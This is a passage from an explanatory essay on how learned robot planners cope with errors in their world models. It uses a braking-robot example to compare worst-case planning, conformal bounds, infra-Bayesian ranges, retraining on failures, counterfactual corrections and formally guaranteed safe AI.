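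Suppose the floor is either normal or slippery, and the robot needs twice the distance to stop on a slippery one. It has 3 metres, earns a point for each metre per second, and loses 100 points in a crash:

| Approach speed | Normal floor | Slippery floor | Worst case | Average if 1 floor in 1,000 is slippery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 5 | −95 | −95 | 4.9 |
| 3 m/s | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The worst-case planner always drives at 3 m/s. If only one floor in a thousand is slippery, its average reward is 39% lower than it could have been. The faster approach is better on average whenever fewer than 2% of floors are slippery. A builder who has no idea how common slippery floors are may still think the slower speed is worth the lost reward.

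How well this works depends on which models are in the set. If the set leaves out ice, on which the robot needs four times its normal stopping distance, the robot will crash on ice at the "safe" speed of 3 m/s because it needs 3.6 metres to stop. If the set includes total brake failure, no speed is safe, so the robot never moves.

The usual algorithms add further pessimism because they choose the worst model separately at every step, which keeps the computation manageable. Suppose a route has ten junctions, and either the odd-numbered or the even-numbered ones are congested. A congested junction takes 5 minutes and a clear one takes 1, so the route takes 30 minutes in both cases. A planner that assumes the worst at each junction separately estimates 50 minutes, and would choose a 40-minute route instead.

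Builders can use measured errors to choose the size of the set. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) does this with *conformal prediction*. The builders record the model's error on n test runs. If the next run comes from the same conditions, its error has a probability of at least k/(n + 1) of being no larger than the k-th smallest recorded error. With 99 runs, the 95th smallest error gives a margin that holds at least 95% of the time. The robot may then follow a plan only if every state within the margin is safe.

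This method needs more test runs for longer plans. Dividing a 5% risk equally over 20 steps leaves 0.25% for each, which requires at least 399 runs. The paper therefore also describes a more efficient bound that covers the whole path at once. None of these bounds is valid for conditions outside the tests, so a thousand stopping tests at low speed do not give a valid margin at 8 m/s.

The owner of the fish-pond casino was planning for the worst case, in a rough way, when he set a minimum chance for every event. His numbers no longer worked as probabilities, but they make sense as upper limits. If an event has at most a 95% chance and its opposite at most a 20% chance, the event's chance is between 80% and 95%. A cautious planner uses whichever end of that range is worse for the action it is considering.

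In 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of learning based on such ranges. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent plans for the worst one in the set. This is meant to address the grain-of-truth problem, because an agent too small to represent the true environment may still be able to represent a true statement about it. For example, it might represent "between 10% and 20% of stops on dry floors end in a skid" while assuming nothing about wet floors.

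The agent that assumed a fair coin had either a 40% or a 60% chance of heads could overpay for bets. Suppose it instead assumes only that the chance is somewhere between 40% and 60%, which is true. If it plans for the worst case, it will pay at most 40 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads. It no longer loses money on average, but it turns down 45-cent tickets that would have earned it an average of five cents each.

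An agent that learns with a set of distributions may apply Bayes' rule to each one separately and then plan for the worst one left. This can lead it to abandon a plan that it had good reason to adopt at the start. Infra-Bayesian updating avoids this by also tracking the reward the agent would have expected if events had gone differently. The theory consists mainly of theorems about idealised agents and does not provide a planner that robot builders could use as is.

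### Staying near familiar actions

A planner can avoid the unusual actions that tend to cause model errors, rather than measure the errors themselves. In *Back on Track*, a robot arm normally follows a trained policy. A separate network estimates how close the policy is to finishing the task, and when progress stalls, a planner takes over briefly. It starts from the policy's next ten movements and searches only among variations on them. Those movements are described by 60 numbers, but 13 directions account for 98% of the variation in recorded movements, so the planner searches only along those 13. It carries out the start of the best sequence, then returns control to the policy.

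Success rose from 72.6% to 81.5% on ten simulated kitchen tasks and from 40% to 60% on a real arm. These figures are for the whole method, so they don't measure how much staying near familiar actions contributed.

The recordings have to include the kind of correction the robot will need. They probably did in the simulated tests, where the researchers moved the objects and changed the arm's starting position to make the policy fail more often, and recorded the policy under those same disturbances. The search also doesn't change the policy's gripper command, so it can't correct a grip that closes too early. As with MuZero, a planner that stays close to familiar behaviour will miss a good plan that looks very different.

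Staying close to the demonstrations does not rule out exploitation of the model's errors either. Sommer and Schilling also kept every action within a set range of the demonstrated actions, and their planner still exploited errors.

### Retraining on failed plans

That planner, RP1, is a network that learns to improve plans. It receives the current plan, the critic's score for the predicted result, and the direction of change that would raise or lower the score, then outputs a revised plan. Once trained, it needs only 9 rollouts per decision, compared with CEM's 9,000. But RP1 trains entirely inside a fixed learned model, so the model's errors can become part of what RP1 learns.

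When Sommer and Schilling looked at its failures on the cube task, they found grasps that missed the cube and that LeWorldModel nonetheless predicted would pick it up. More search can't fix that. They let the planner act in the simulator, recorded what happened, trained the model further on the recordings and then retrained the planner. Researchers call this kind of loop Dyna, after a 1991 design by Richard Sutton that combines real and imagined experience. These are the results with the goal 25 steps away:

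| Model | Success before | Success after | Rescaled score before | Rescaled score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 92.7% | 95.0% | 83.4% | 88.6% |
| PLDM | 85.3% | 93.3% | 66.6% | 84.8% |

The paper labels the rescaled score "hard", but it comes from the same tasks. A robot that does nothing passes 56% of them, so the score measures how much of the remaining 44% the planner gains:

(success − 56) / 44.

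Failures fell by about a third with LeWorldModel and by more than half with PLDM. LeWorldModel's drop is only 2.3 percentage points, and some of it may be luck. Sommer and Schilling ran two rounds and reported whichever did better on validation tasks. For LeWorldModel, the first round did better, so collecting more failures doesn't always help.

This remedy has an advantage over collecting data at random because it finds the errors that affect the planner's choices. The braking robot would need only one such run. Adding a stop from 8 m/s to its three slow runs changes the fitted line to about 0.95v − 1.37, which predicts 2.4 metres at 4 m/s and 3.4 at 5. The robot then picks 4 m/s. The straight line is still the wrong shape, but the robot now drives slightly too slowly instead of too fast to stop in time. The builders would have to record the 8 m/s stop on open ground, because near the wall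 the robot would crash before it finished braking.

The remedy therefore works only if the robot can survive the failures and they happen often enough to record. If an error causes one failure in a thousand episodes, there is about a 90% chance that it will cause none in a hundred episodes. The retrained planner may also exploit new errors in the corrected model. Sommer and Schilling say that retraining reduced the exploitation but did not end it, and that nobody yet knows when it will come back.

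### Learning from a single surprise

Retraining takes many recordings, but a robot can sometimes learn something useful from one surprising result. In the earlier example, half the floors are wet, but they look the same as the dry ones to the robot's camera. A soft stop takes 4 metres on a dry floor and 10 on a wet one, and a hard stop takes 2 or 6. The best model predicts the averages, 7 metres for a soft stop and 4 for a hard one. If the robot brakes softly and takes 10 metres, the floor must be wet, so a hard stop would have taken 6 metres rather than the 4 the model predicts.

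The model's prediction is still 4 metres, because it ignores what the long stop revealed about the floor. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proposes a correction that needs no extra training:

result of the other action ≈ observed result + (prediction for the other action − prediction for the action taken).

This gives 10 + (4 − 7) = 7 metres. The true distance is 6, so the correction halves the error from 2 metres to 1, and it does the same on a dry floor. The correction would be exact if the hidden cause added the same distance to both kinds of stop, as a delay in the brakes would, but water adds 6 metres to a soft stop and 4 to a hard one.

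A ratio measures how well the correction should work:

ρ = (variance of the difference between the two results) / (variance of the other action's result),

where both variances run over the possible hidden causes. For the two floors, ρ is 1/4. If ρ is below 1, the correction is better than ignoring the surprise, and if it is above 1, it is worse. When the action and the hidden cause act as separate forces, like a boat's engine and the current, ρ shrinks at least as fast as the square of the step's duration, so halving a short step cuts it to about a quarter or less. But, as with other counterfactual questions, ordinary recordings can never confirm that ρ is small.

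The correction also cancels any error the model makes equally for both actions. On four simulated systems, including a robot hand and liquid in a moving container, it raised the share of variation the model explained from 38–46% to 86–96%.

In the planning test, each system took one action, and the planner then had to find another action that would have reached a given goal under the same disturbance. Across five systems, planning with the corrected model succeeded in 35% to 69% of cases, compared with 9% to 25% for the uncorrected model. A planner that had the exact simulator but had not seen the result of the first action succeeded in 14% to 23%. Seeing one result therefore helped more than knowing the exact dynamics, at least in these tests, which were designed to make the hidden disturbance matter a lot.

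The correction is based on past disturbances, so it helps with the next action only if the disturbance lasts. When one fault persisted through three steps, the correction raised success rates from 4–25% to 11–51%. When the disturbance changed at every step, the correction made little difference. With no disturbance, it lowered success by 4 to 15 percentage points when replanning, presumably because it treated the model's errors as a disturbance.

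The correction works badly for a worn motor that delivers only a fraction of each command. In that test, the corrected model explained at most 11% of the variation, compared with about 41% for the uncorrected model. The correction also fails when an arm may or may not touch a block. The effect of a small push then depends on whether they touch, and the correction did worse than no correction, even with exact average predictions from the simulator.

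### Proofs that hold only in the model

Most of these remedies make failures rarer without establishing how rare they are. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stricter standard for powerful AI systems, similar to the one for aircraft and nuclear plants. It calls for a world model that describes how the system's actions affect the world, a safety specification that defines mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in the model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it won't.

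Suppose the braking robot must stop within 3 metres. The fitted line predicts that the longest stop from any speed up to 8 m/s is 2.87 metres, so a verifier can prove that every permitted speed is safe. The proof is valid for the fitted line, but the robot still hits the wall because its true stopping distance is longer than the line predicts.

Dalrymple and colleagues expect models to be imperfect and rank them by how much safety they could offer. A trained black-box simulator, which is what most learned planners use, is at level 1 of 5. Higher levels include models that human experts have fully audited and models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law. They also give a simple way to allow for error. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

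(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.001, this is 99% for ten steps, 90% for a hundred and 37% for a thousand. To get 99% over a thousand steps, the builders need an ε of about 0.00001. They have to get that number from evidence about the world, because the proof can't provide it.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes this objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, arguing that the proposal only moves the problem because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. In *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Andrew Dickson illustrates the objection with the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Engineers proved that its software would not fail through bugs of its own, but the proof did not cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. Removing the software risk would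 lower a 50% chance of failure to about 40%.

Nora Ammann, who helped write the original proposal, replies in *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI* that the model doesn't have to be exact, but it does have to be a *sound over-approximation*, meaning that the outcomes it allows include whatever really happens. Such a model might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. She suggests expressing this kind of uncertainty with ranges of probability, including infra-Bayesian ones.

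For the braking robot, the builders could replace the line with the claim that the robot never needs more than v²/7 metres to stop. This limit overestimates the stopping distance at every speed, but the claim is true, and a verifier can use it to prove that 4 m/s is safe. The verifier can't prove that 5 m/s is safe, even though that speed is, so the robot scores one point less. The guarantee requires caution, as in any worst-case plan. The builders also need a reason to believe the limit at speeds they haven't tested, such as a measurement of the floor's grip and the laws of friction.

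Ammann and Dickson disagree about how far this approach can go. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating an entire human body, which is far beyond current science. Ammann answers that showing a virus to be harmless takes much less, because it would be enough to show that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and she acknowledges that the full defence she has in mind is beyond present capabilities. Still, her example shows that proving something safe can be easier than fully predicting its effects.

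One of her two safeguards for cases where the model is wrong is a monitor that compares observations with the model and switches to a more cautious controller when they don't fit. The guarantee holds only if the model is right, and a monitor can catch signs that it isn't, so it seems too harsh to say, as a commenter on her post did, that a real guarantee would make a monitor pointless. But as with replanning, the first sign may come too late.

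The other safeguard addresses that weakness by letting an aggressive controller act only while a simple backup controller could still bring the system to safety. The verifier has to check this only a couple of steps ahead. The braking robot could speed up as long as full braking, begun two steps later, would still stop it in time. This makes the proof much shorter, but the proof depends on the prediction for full braking, which the robot's builders got wrong.

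Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, it must be possible to model the world accurately enough to check those plans. The general-agents theorem gives this some support, since it implies that a competent agent must have learned an accurate model. But the theorem's bound is loosest for rare events, which matter most to a safety proof, and people cannot audit a model inside a network.

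Ammann thinks the approach is best suited to areas with solid science and little chaos, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She considers it unsuitable for chatbots or for anything that depends on what one particular person does.

Much of the practical work since then has come from *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme run by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme originally included a project to train AI systems to produce the models and proofs, but ARIA cancelled that project in late 2025. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose AI had improved faster than he expected and would soon have many of the necessary skills.

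In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that the £18 million set aside for this training went into tools for writing and checking proofs. The programme's first applications are in cybersecurity. Software suits the method because people wrote its rules, as they did those of chess, so the model can match the program exactly, apart from hardware faults. A US military research programme has already put formally verified software on real systems, including a crewed helicopter, and the software withstood attacks by teams of experts. Applications to physical systems such as energy grids are to follow, and Ammann promises that planning tools there will come with guarantees "relative to a formal model".

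Better proof tools don't make a learned model more accurate. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that existing methods could not give strong assurances about how the most advanced AI systems behave. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn simplified models that a verifier can analyse, and cites earlier work that measured how much accuracy such models lose.

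When engineers compress a large linear simulation into a small one, they can calculate in advance how wrong the small one's predictions might be. *Reduced-Order Models* (2026) reports that no accepted method does the same for a neural network that predicts dynamics. The most rigorous guarantee it reports for a learned model covers whether the latent states have the right structure, but not how wrong a given prediction may be. That guarantee also assumes normally distributed latent states and noise that never changes in character. These assumptions exclude most of what happens when a gripper closes on a piece of fruit.
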